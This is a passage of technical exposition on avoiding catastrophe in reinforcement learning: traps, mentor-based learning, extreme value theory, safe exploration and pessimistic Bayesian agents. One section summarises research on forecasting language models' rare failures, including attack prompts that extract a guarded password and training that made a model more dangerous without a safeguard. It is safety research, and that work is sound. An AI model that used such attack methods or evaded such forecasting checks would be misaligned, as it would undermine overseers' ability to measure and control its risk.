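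Risk aversion doesn't help the agent choose. If it considers both worlds equally likely, each action has an equal chance of yielding 1,000 points or nothing, so the two actions have the same value under CVaR and every other law-invariant risk measure. An agent that plans for the worst possible world can't choose either, because for each action, the worst world is the one where that action leads to Hell. To break the tie, the agent would need some reason to suspect one action more than the other.

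### When the agent can do nothing

A real agent can often decline to choose. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees a new situation in every round and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy does well in one familiar situation, and that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ points for each unit of distance between situations.

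Suppose $L=1$, the run lasts 1,000 rounds and every situation lies 1,000 units from the familiar one. As far as the agent can tell, committing might earn 1 point each time or lose 999. If committing loses points, an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least 999. If committing earns points, an agent that always abstains has a regret of 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the distance grows with the length of the run in this way.

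Risk aversion does break this tie, in favour of abstaining. If abstaining is harmless, the agent stays safe, but it never finds out whether committing would have been better, because abstaining gives it no information about the other option. Abstaining is not always harmless. For example, it is dangerous for a car to stop in the fast lane.

The opposite policy can be far worse. Standard bandit algorithms, which learn to choose between actions by comparing their payoffs, start by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from familiar ones infinite, trying an action even once can have an infinite expected loss.

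### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

Heaven or Hell involves one blind choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens to an agent that keeps exploring a dangerous world. Their agent meets a standard called *strong asymptotic optimality*, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ the future reward that the agent can expect in world $\nu$, and $V^*_\nu$ the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Both values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent must satisfy

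$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 in every *computable* world, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

This standard is lenient in one way. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent stuck in an inescapable hell meets it, because no other policy could do better from there. The standard is demanding because an agent must meet it in "every computable world".

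The theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs one assumption about the true world, which they call *No Heaven*, that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

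The title comes from applying this to the event "the agent is destroyed". Either the agent is destroyed, or it ends up unable to destroy itself even if it tries, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. It suits a car better, because a car that is unable to crash is probably also unable to drive.

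The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent drives a car that regularly passes the turning to a mountain track where falling rocks destroy one car in a hundred. The agent has taken the track twenty times, earned little reward and given up on it. Its experience also fits a world that has been identical so far, but in which the twenty-first trip leads to maximal reward forever. That world is computable, so the agent has to do well there too.

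In that world the best policy has a value of 1 each time the car reaches the turning. The agent's value stays below 1, because it never takes the track again and, by the No Heaven assumption, its other roads don't give the maximum reward. The gap between the two values does not shrink to zero, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent must take the track a twenty-first time, and the same argument then applies to the twenty-second. In general, it must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

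If each trip destroys the car with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $N$ trips is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 trips, and it approaches zero as the number of trips grows.

The paper recounts that one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a great deal, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

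The theorem does not specify when this happens, so the agent might work well for a century first. It also does not apply to most software, which is not guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world. It covers the three most interesting asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, and those three try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. A weaker standard, which requires the gap to vanish only on average over time, leads to a similar result.

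The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up some exploration, which is often sensible. In an example from the same paper, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The other action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having already come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

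Risk aversion can also make an agent stop exploring, but as with the hot stove, nothing ensures that it stops before a fatal try.

### A mentor and similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent more than trial and error. It has a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy that shows it what to do whenever it asks. It can also generalise from one situation to a similar one. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ the mentor's action there. Then

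$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds is the product of its chances in the individual rounds. The agent never observes $\mu$, but reusing the mentor's answer from a nearby situation $x'$ is nearly as safe as asking again.

A useful agent should need its mentor less over time, so the number of questions it asks should grow more slowly than $T$. Theorem 4.1 shows that no algorithm can do this safely in general. For any such algorithm, there are worlds in which the mentor always avoids catastrophe but the agent's probability of causing one approaches 1 as $T$ grows. This is true even if the agent knows in advance both $L$ and every situation it will face.

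In one such world, every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into $f$ equal sections. There are two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability $L/(2f)$. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the action that is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without breaking the similarity condition. The agent therefore can't use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

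Suppose the agent asks 100 questions over a million rounds and $L=1$. The proof sets $f$, the number of sections, to roughly the square root of the product of questions and rounds, which is 10,000 here. At least 9,900 sections contain no question, so the agent can only guess in them. It guesses wrong in about 495,000 rounds, with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

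The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections instead of 10,000, the risk from the wrong action would never exceed one in two million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and be safe from then on.

This is a rather artificial worst case. The mentor's behaviour follows no pattern that an agent could learn, whereas on a real road a rule like "brake for pedestrians" covers many situations. The agent also gets no warning from near misses, though Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that a real agent could sometimes detect them. They have an algorithm, described in a later section, that avoids the problem if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple class. The theorem shows that access to a mentor and a sense of similarity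 do not guarantee safety unless something also limits how complicated the right behaviour can be.

### What regret guarantees assume

Researchers have nevertheless proved sublinear regret for many reinforcement learning algorithms, but only under assumptions that exclude Hell or stop counting the reward lost there.

Suppose an agent driving a car earns 1 point for every step on the road and nothing in a ravine. If it drives into the ravine after 10 steps of a 1,000-step run, its regret is 990, because staying on the road would have earned 1,000 points. If the experimenter supplies a new car every 100 steps, the agent loses only 90 points by driving into the ravine, and it can still achieve sublinear regret by doing so less and less often.

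Other proofs do without resets but assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the core difficulty of learning by acting, and contrasts them with *ergodic* MDPs, in which the agent can revisit every state whatever it has done. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that sublinear regret is impossible in general environments, but that in recoverable ones it follows from a form of asymptotic optimality. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) also uses recoverability as a condition under which one policy can succeed across a class of environments. In bandit problems, where actions don't affect later situations, it is enough to assume that no single action has an unlimited expected loss.

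A third group of proofs measures regret against the best policy from the agent's current position. Once the car is in the ravine, every policy earns zero, so the car adds no further regret. Plaut and colleagues reject this measure. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell keeps falling further behind a mentor in Heaven.

Even with the right comparison, sublinear regret is a weak safety guarantee. A fleet that causes 1,000 deaths in its first million trips and 10,000 in its first hundred million has a death rate falling towards zero, and if each death counts as a fixed loss, its regret can be sublinear. This is why Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total probability of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average per round.

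According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If an agent picks one of four directions at random in 1% of its steps, and one direction leads over a cliff, it has a 92% chance of falling within 1,000 visits to the edge.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

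Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions that avoid the Heaven or Hell problem into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help.

A program that chooses headlines for a website can rely on recovering from its mistakes, since a bad headline loses a few readers and the program can replace it the next day. No agent can rely on recovering from a catastrophe, which is by definition unrecoverable.

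The agent relies on prior knowledge to decide which action to avoid. In some work, it knows the exact safety rule from the start. In other work, it knows one safe fallback policy, how far below the permitted harm that policy stays, and the most harm any single step can do. Suppose the fallback stays 1 unit below the permitted average and an experiment can add at most 10 units. The agent can then experiment in a tenth of its steps without exceeding the limit on average. If an experiment could add ten million units, the agent could experiment only once in ten million steps, and if the harm had no upper limit, it could not experiment at all.

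Liaw and Plaut replace the limit on harm with a limit on how quickly rewards change between situations. Their agent commits only near situations it knows, and achieves sublinear regret if its situations come independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee weakens steeply as the number of features describing a situation grows, and it depends on the designer's choice of what counts as similar.

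With outside help, the agent can learn from someone who already knows that an action is fatal. Kosoy's agent, for example, hands doubtful decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

Kosoy notes that for any task people can do, people already have the knowledge needed to avoid its traps. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the agent, either as a formal specification or through a human who takes part in the learning. Plaut and colleagues suggest that experience that is bad but not catastrophic could be another source, though their model leaves it out. Someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may handle food more carefully afterwards. An agent could learn in the same way, but only if it assumed that harms it has survived are evidence about worse ones.

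## Estimating unseen losses from milder ones

*Extreme value theory* treats moderate losses as evidence about larger ones that nobody has seen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels. An agent can similarly fit a curve to the large losses in its record and extend the curve past the largest one. Unlike a plug-in estimate, the curve can give positive probability to losses missing from the sample.

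### The generalized Pareto distribution

The usual method starts with a high threshold $u$. For every loss above it, the analyst records the *excess*, which is the loss minus $u$. If the threshold is high enough, the excesses from a wide range of distributions approximately follow one family of curves, much as averages of many independent numbers follow the bell curve. In this family, the *generalized Pareto distribution*, the probability that an excess $Y$ is larger than $y$ is

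$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the probability falls as $y$ grows. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail than this exponential, and a negative $\xi$ caps the loss at $u-\sigma/\xi$.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set out the resulting risk formulas. If $p_u$ is the share of losses above the threshold and $\alpha$ is a smaller fraction, then for any nonzero $\xi$ below 1,

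$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\sigma-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

Suppose 5% of losses exceed a threshold of 10 and the scale is 4. For the worst 0.1% of losses (the 99.9% level), $p_u/\alpha$ is 50. With a shape of 0.3, $50^{0.3}$ is about 3.23, so value-at-risk is about 39.8. CVaR is then $(39.8+4-3)/0.7$, or about 58.3. Both estimates change greatly with the shape.

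| Shape $\xi$ | Value-at-risk, worst 0.1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% | CVaR, worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 28.1 |
| 0 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 57.3 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 39.8 | 58.3 | 486 |
| 0.5 | 58.6 | 115 | 3,580 |

The answer depends mostly on the fitted shape, and more so the further the analyst extrapolates. The shape is also hard to estimate. With $k$ excesses, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. A record of 1,000 losses would have about 50 above the threshold, so if the true shape is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.18. An analyst could easily estimate the shape as 0.1 and underestimate the one-in-a-million CVaR by a factor of almost five.

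The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary losses that don't follow the curve, but low enough to leave enough excesses to fit it. The theorem behind the method applies as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss, but doesn't determine how close it must be for a given problem.

### Policy gradients for catastrophic losses

Troop and Godin (2019) applied this method to bandit problems in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fitted a generalized Pareto tail to an agent's estimates of each action's value. Davar and colleagues used the method in a policy gradient algorithm.

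Their algorithm, POTPG, runs a batch of episodes and tests 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses, to find one above which the curve fits acceptably. It then calculates CVaR from the formula. To determine how to improve the policy, it changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates the batch again with the same random numbers and threshold, and measures the change in CVaR.

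The first test used artificial losses with a known best policy. The agent minimised CVaR for the worst 0.2% of losses, with 2,000 simulated losses in each round, so the standard plug-in estimate used only four of them. POTPG approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. However, the losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so the fitted curve was certain to have the right form.

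In the second, more realistic test, a bank has sold an option that will cost it money if a share price rises, and it must decide how much of one kind of price risk to offset by buying other options. Davar and colleagues ran a million simulations for each of several policies and found that the best share to offset was about 60%. They then ran POTPG and the standard method 100 times each on much smaller samples. POTPG's errors were much lower, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths rather than 10,000. Neither method settled on exactly the right share, because both are biased in small samples.

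This policy has a single parameter. POTPG has to simulate a new batch for every parameter, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid the extra simulations by estimating the curve from the average excess $\bar Y$ and the variance of the excesses $S^2$:

$$\hat\xi=\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\bar Y(1-\hat\xi).$$

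With the threshold fixed, an algorithm can differentiate CVaR with respect to every network parameter at once. The drawback is that $\hat\xi$ can never reach 0.5, however heavy the tail. In the earlier example, a shape of 0.8 would give a CVaR of 577 for the worst 0.1%, compared with 115 for a shape of 0.5.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin also tested their method on a bank that has sold an option. The share price starts at 100, and after 63 trading days the bank must pay any amount by which it exceeds 140. The price jumps once every ten years on average, usually upwards by about half. Two networks with the same design and training data learned to adjust the bank's shareholding every day. One minimised the plug-in CVaR for the worst 0.1% of losses and the other minimised the extrapolated CVaR.

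| Loss after hedging | Plug-in CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All conditions, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| All conditions, largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme conditions, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme conditions, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme conditions, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The first three rows come from 100,000 new price paths, and the last three from 3,000 paths on which the option's payout was among the highest 0.1%. The advantage under extreme conditions held for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this advantage doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In an earlier comparison over four training runs, the extrapolating networks improved faster at first, but both kinds of network ended with similar CVaR for the worst 0.1%.

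The test shows that extrapolation helps when extreme losses are scarce, but it provides little evidence about losses that are absent. Even the smallest training set contained more than 1,000 paths with a jump, and about 50 of the extreme kind. The earlier record of 1,000 crash-free trips that each cost 1 has no excesses to fit, so both algorithms fall back on the plug-in estimate, which is 1.

### Forecasting a model's worst failures

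Extrapolation can also estimate how badly a trained system will fail in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that complies with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably produce no failures, but ten billion user prompts would produce about a hundred.

One way to estimate unseen losses starts from a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. For each prompt, a tester records the probability $p$ of a harmful response, not just whether the model failed, and converts it into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the score often rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in rarity. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −3, which corresponds to a probability of two in a billion, and one in 1,000 scores above −2, or 0.06%. Extending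 this pattern gives −1 for one prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 7%, and 0 for one in 100,000, or 37%. The tester can thus predict serious failures without having seen any.

Predictions of unseen losses from milder ones can be badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts flagged as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The prediction for the worst prompt was too low for every model. In one case, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

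They trace such errors to three sources. Random variation in the test set usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that users will send, the forecast is too low. In that case a better forecasting method may not help, because a model's scores on common prompts may carry no information about its scores on the rare ones.

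Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They extrapolate from the test set, measure the error on the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce that error. A safeguard blocks adjustments aimed at raising any input's risk score, because the model can otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without the safeguard, the forecast error fell by almost 90% while the highest probability of a failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

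In the main experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of prompts came from an algorithm that searches for effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. Ordinary training to keep the secret and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent moved through small grids, a few of which were full of traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the agent trained for higher returns. A statistical correction raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

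The method needs the rare inputs during training because it works by reducing forecast error on them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new grids, but only of the kinds they had trained on. The method is most useful to a developer who already knows the rare dangers and wants reliable forecasts about them from small test sets.

### Exploring outwards from safe states

An agent that explores on its own can use a similar idea, that danger rises gradually from one place to the next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing the settings of a medical device without hurting the patient. The agent needs a measurable safety score, a minimum acceptable score $h$, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how much the score can change per unit of distance. It may try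 a new point $s$ if there is a point $s'$, already known to be safe, for which

$$\ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

Here $\ell(s')$ is a cautious estimate of the score at $s'$, and $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the points.

Suppose a robot stands where the score is 6, the minimum safe score is 0, and the score can fall by at most 2 points per metre. The robot can safely move 3 metres. If the score actually falls by 1 point per metre, the robot measures 3 there and can move another 1.5 metres, then 0.75, and so on. It gets ever closer to the edge of the safe area, 6 metres from the start, but never crosses it.

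In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extend the rule to agents that must travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires that the agent can reach the new state from a safe one and return along a safe path, so that it doesn't get trapped. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and that the limits on the safety score are correct.

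In a simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover over a real height map of Mars. Slopes steeper than 30° could damage the rover, and the map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move, while a version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. The experiment used settings tuned to the terrain and a narrower margin of uncertainty than the proof requires, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

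Such shortcuts are common and can be dangerous. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial problem. They used a valid limit $L$ but replaced the margin the theory prescribes with a popular fixed one, and SafeOpt tried an unsafe point in 2,862 runs. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most algorithms of this type still fix the margin by hand.

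Fiedler and colleagues developed versions that keep their guarantees. One of them needs no limit on the function's complexity for safety, but all of them need $L$. The agent can't safely learn $L$ by exploring, because any new point it tried would already have to be safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also assumes a known $L$ and calls this kind of assumption very common. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid limit is not trivial in practice.

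### Gradual and sudden hazards

Extreme value theory and safe exploration both assume that the catastrophe lies on the same continuum as milder losses. This is plausible for hazards that produce *near-misses*, events that almost end in an accident.

Suppose a car records how close it comes to pedestrians, and in 5% of encounters the gap is under 2 metres. An analyst can treat the shortfall below 2 metres as the excess loss, so a collision is an excess of 2 metres. If the fitted scale is 0.4 metres and the shape is 0, the estimated chance of a collision is $0.05\,e^{-5}$, or about one in 3,000 encounters. This is a useful warning drawn from a record with no collisions. But with a shape of −0.1 the estimate falls to one in 20,000, and with a shape of −0.2 the curve ends at exactly 2 metres, so the estimate is zero and collisions again get no weight, which is the problem extrapolation was supposed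 to solve.

Caution also makes near-misses scarcer, because a car that learns to stay 3 metres from pedestrians will rarely record a gap under 2 metres.

A sudden hazard may produce no near-misses. Suppose the losses from ordinary delays follow the earlier curve, with a threshold of 10, a scale of 4 and a shape of 0.3. Independently of the delays, one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash with a loss of 10,000. An analyst with a crash-free record who fitted the delays perfectly would put the chance of a loss of 10,000 or more at about one in 77 billion. Tests of fit would not reveal the problem, because the crash-free data do follow the curve. If crash losses vary in size, the theorem may still hold, but only for a threshold among those losses, where the analyst has no data.

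Safe exploration fails in a similar way. Suppose a robot moves across 1-metre cells, and the safety score is 6 on every cell up to a cliff, where it drops to −100. With $L=2$, the robot on the last safe cell concludes that the next three cells are safe. A valid $L$ would have to be at least 106, but then the robot could never leave its first cell, because $6-106$ is below the minimum safe score of 0. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without prior knowledge of the safety score can't ensure that every state it visits is safe, for instance if the score can change abruptly.

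Some hazards look sudden only because nobody records the right quantity. Lorries may cross a steel bridge on time every day until it collapses, while a crack in one of its beams grows for years. An agent that sees only trip times has no near-misses to extrapolate from, but measurements of the crack could provide hundreds. An engineer can supply these measurements by installing a sensor, but has to know that cracks lead to collapses. A faulty software update to a fleet of cars may offer no such quantity, since the cars drive normally until it arrives.

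## Priors and sets of possible worlds

An agent can't extrapolate to a hazard that causes no near-misses, but it can still allow for one if somebody gives it a suitable prior. Before any data arrive, the prior spreads probability over many possible worlds, including worlds where a bridge collapses or the next software update is faulty. Evidence then shifts the probability between those worlds.

### Weight without observations

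Suppose a lorry planner has two models of a steel bridge. In one the bridge never collapses, and in the other it has a hidden crack and collapses in one crossing out of 1,000. The planner gives the cracked model a weight of 1%. The probability of a collapse on the first crossing is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, although the planner has no record of any collapse. If a collapse costs 10 million, the expected loss is 100 per crossing.

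Bayes' rule updates the weight $w(\nu)$ of each model $\nu$ after data $D$:

$$w(\nu\mid D)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(D)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(D)},$$

where $\nu(D)$ is the probability of the data under that model. A run of 1,000 safe crossings has a probability of 37% under the cracked model and 100% under the sound one. The weight of the cracked model falls from 1% to about 0.37%, and the expected loss falls from 100 to 37.

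If a model starts with a weight of zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero whatever the data, so the weight stays at zero. A planner whose only model is that the bridge is sound learns nothing from safe crossings, and if the bridge collapses, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a purely predictive AI system to check the actions of other systems. It warns that the predictive system's estimates become undefined when a question assumes a scenario with near-zero probability, and suggests that the system should refuse such questions, especially if harm could result.

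The *Dirichlet* prior is a common choice for models with many states. It works like a set of imaginary observations. The designer might enter 0.99 imaginary crossings that end with the bridge standing and 0.01 that end in a collapse. After 1,000 real crossings without a collapse, the estimated probability of a collapse is 0.01/1,001, or about one in 100,000. If the designer had entered zero imaginary collapses, the estimate would be zero after any number of safe crossings. It would also be zero for any state the designer forgot to list.

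### Risk aversion about chance and about models

An agent with a prior over worlds can apply a risk measure to its uncertainty about which world it is in, as well as to chance. Rigter and colleagues do both at once by minimising CVaR at level $\alpha$ in a *Bayes-adaptive* MDP. The agent's state in this MDP includes everything it has observed so far, so it can plan for what it will learn as it acts.

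They prove that this is the same as planning against an adversary who can distort two things. The adversary multiplies the prior weight of each possible world $T$ by a factor $\delta(T)$, and multiplies the probability of each step within that world by a factor $\xi_T$. Along any possible sequence of steps, the factors must satisfy

$$\delta(T)\,\prod_i \xi_T(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})\le\frac1\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0.1\%$ the budget is 1,000. In the bridge example, the adversary could raise the weight of the cracked model tenfold, to 10%, and the probability of a collapse within that model a hundredfold, to 0.1. This raises the probability of a collapse on the first crossing from one in 100,000 to one in 100. As before, the adversary cannot raise a weight of zero.

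Rigter and colleagues tested the method on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages 10/11 under the prior but is probably close to either 0 or 1. A planner that uses only the average calculates the chance of six straight losses as about one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior, the chance is 1.9%, because each loss is evidence that the chance of winning is low, which makes further losses more likely.

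Both planners tried to maximise their average result in the worst 3% of games. The planner that used the average probability ended those games with nothing, while the Bayes-adaptive agent hardly bet and kept its 10 units. An agent that ignored risk finished with an average of 59. In a driving task with uncertain traffic, the Bayes-adaptive agent's average return in the worst fifth of trips was 27.8, compared with 20.4 for the planner that used average probabilities.

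These tests drew the true world from the agent's own prior, so they could not show what happens when the prior excludes the true world. The method also takes a lot of computation. The agent ran 100,000 simulations before its first move in these small tasks, and it can't use complex priors because it has to recalculate its beliefs at every point in its search.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates ignorance from chance. It first calculates the expected return in each possible world, then averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of worlds. Suppose a familiar road has a 100-minute delay on a random one day in ten. A new road is either always clear, with a probability of 90%, or always has a 100-minute delay. On a single drive, both roads have the same distribution of delays, so the ordinary CVaR for the worst 10% is 100 minutes on each. Averaging within each world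 first gives 10 minutes for the familiar road and 100 for the new one.

If the agent will make many drives, the new road may still be worth trying, since one drive would reveal whether it is clear. A Bayes-adaptive planner accounts for this benefit. If the first drive may be fatal, the agent gains this benefit only in worlds where it survives.

More recent work treats these methods as one family. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) characterises which law-invariant risk measures over uncertain transition probabilities an agent can optimise one step at a time. In *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), the agent recalculates the risk as its beliefs change, so its policy changes too.

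### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) plan for a worst case over worlds. Their agent starts with a prior over a large set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$. If $\mathcal M^\beta_t$ is this set, $h_{<t}$ the history so far and $V^\pi_\nu$ the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, the agent follows

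$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose the agent must choose between a mountain road and a detour. It assigns 90% probability to the road being dry, 6% to ice and 3% to a missing bridge. The road is worth 0.9 if dry, 0.5 if icy and 0 if the bridge is missing, while the detour is worth 0.6 in all three cases. An agent that averages over its models takes the road, which is worth at least 0.84 on average. With $\beta=0.95$, the set contains only the dry and icy models, because together they already cover 96%. The road's worst case in this set is 0.5, so an agent that decides by the worst case takes the detour. The missing bridge doesn't affect this decision because it is outside the set.

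Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can act in the agent's place. The agent also keeps beliefs about the mentor's policy. At every step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

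Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long either takes. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

### A world that ends badly after event E

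The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent driving onto a cracked bridge. A program must be able to determine from the history and the current action whether $E$ is happening. Let $\mu$ be the true world, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and always exceed some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter define a second world, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of zero forever.

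Before $E$ happens, the two worlds assign the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at its starting value:

$$\frac{w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}=c_E.$$

A million uneventful trips cannot lower the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to the truth, whereas the credal sets in the driving task shrink with every crash-free visit.

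As long as $\mu_E$ is in the agent's set, any plan that brings about $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent follows another plan if one has a higher worst-case value, and otherwise the mentor takes over. The agent itself does not cause $E$ in either case.

The proof also has to rule out that $\mu_E$ drops out of the set. This could happen if misleading data made the weights of $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ fall together. Cohen and Hutter use a result about fair games. A gambler cannot have more than a $1/k$ chance of ever multiplying a stake by $k$, and for the same reason the weight of the true world has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever falling to $1/k$ of its starting value. Since $\mu_E$ stays in the set whenever its weight exceeds $1-\beta$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

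$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

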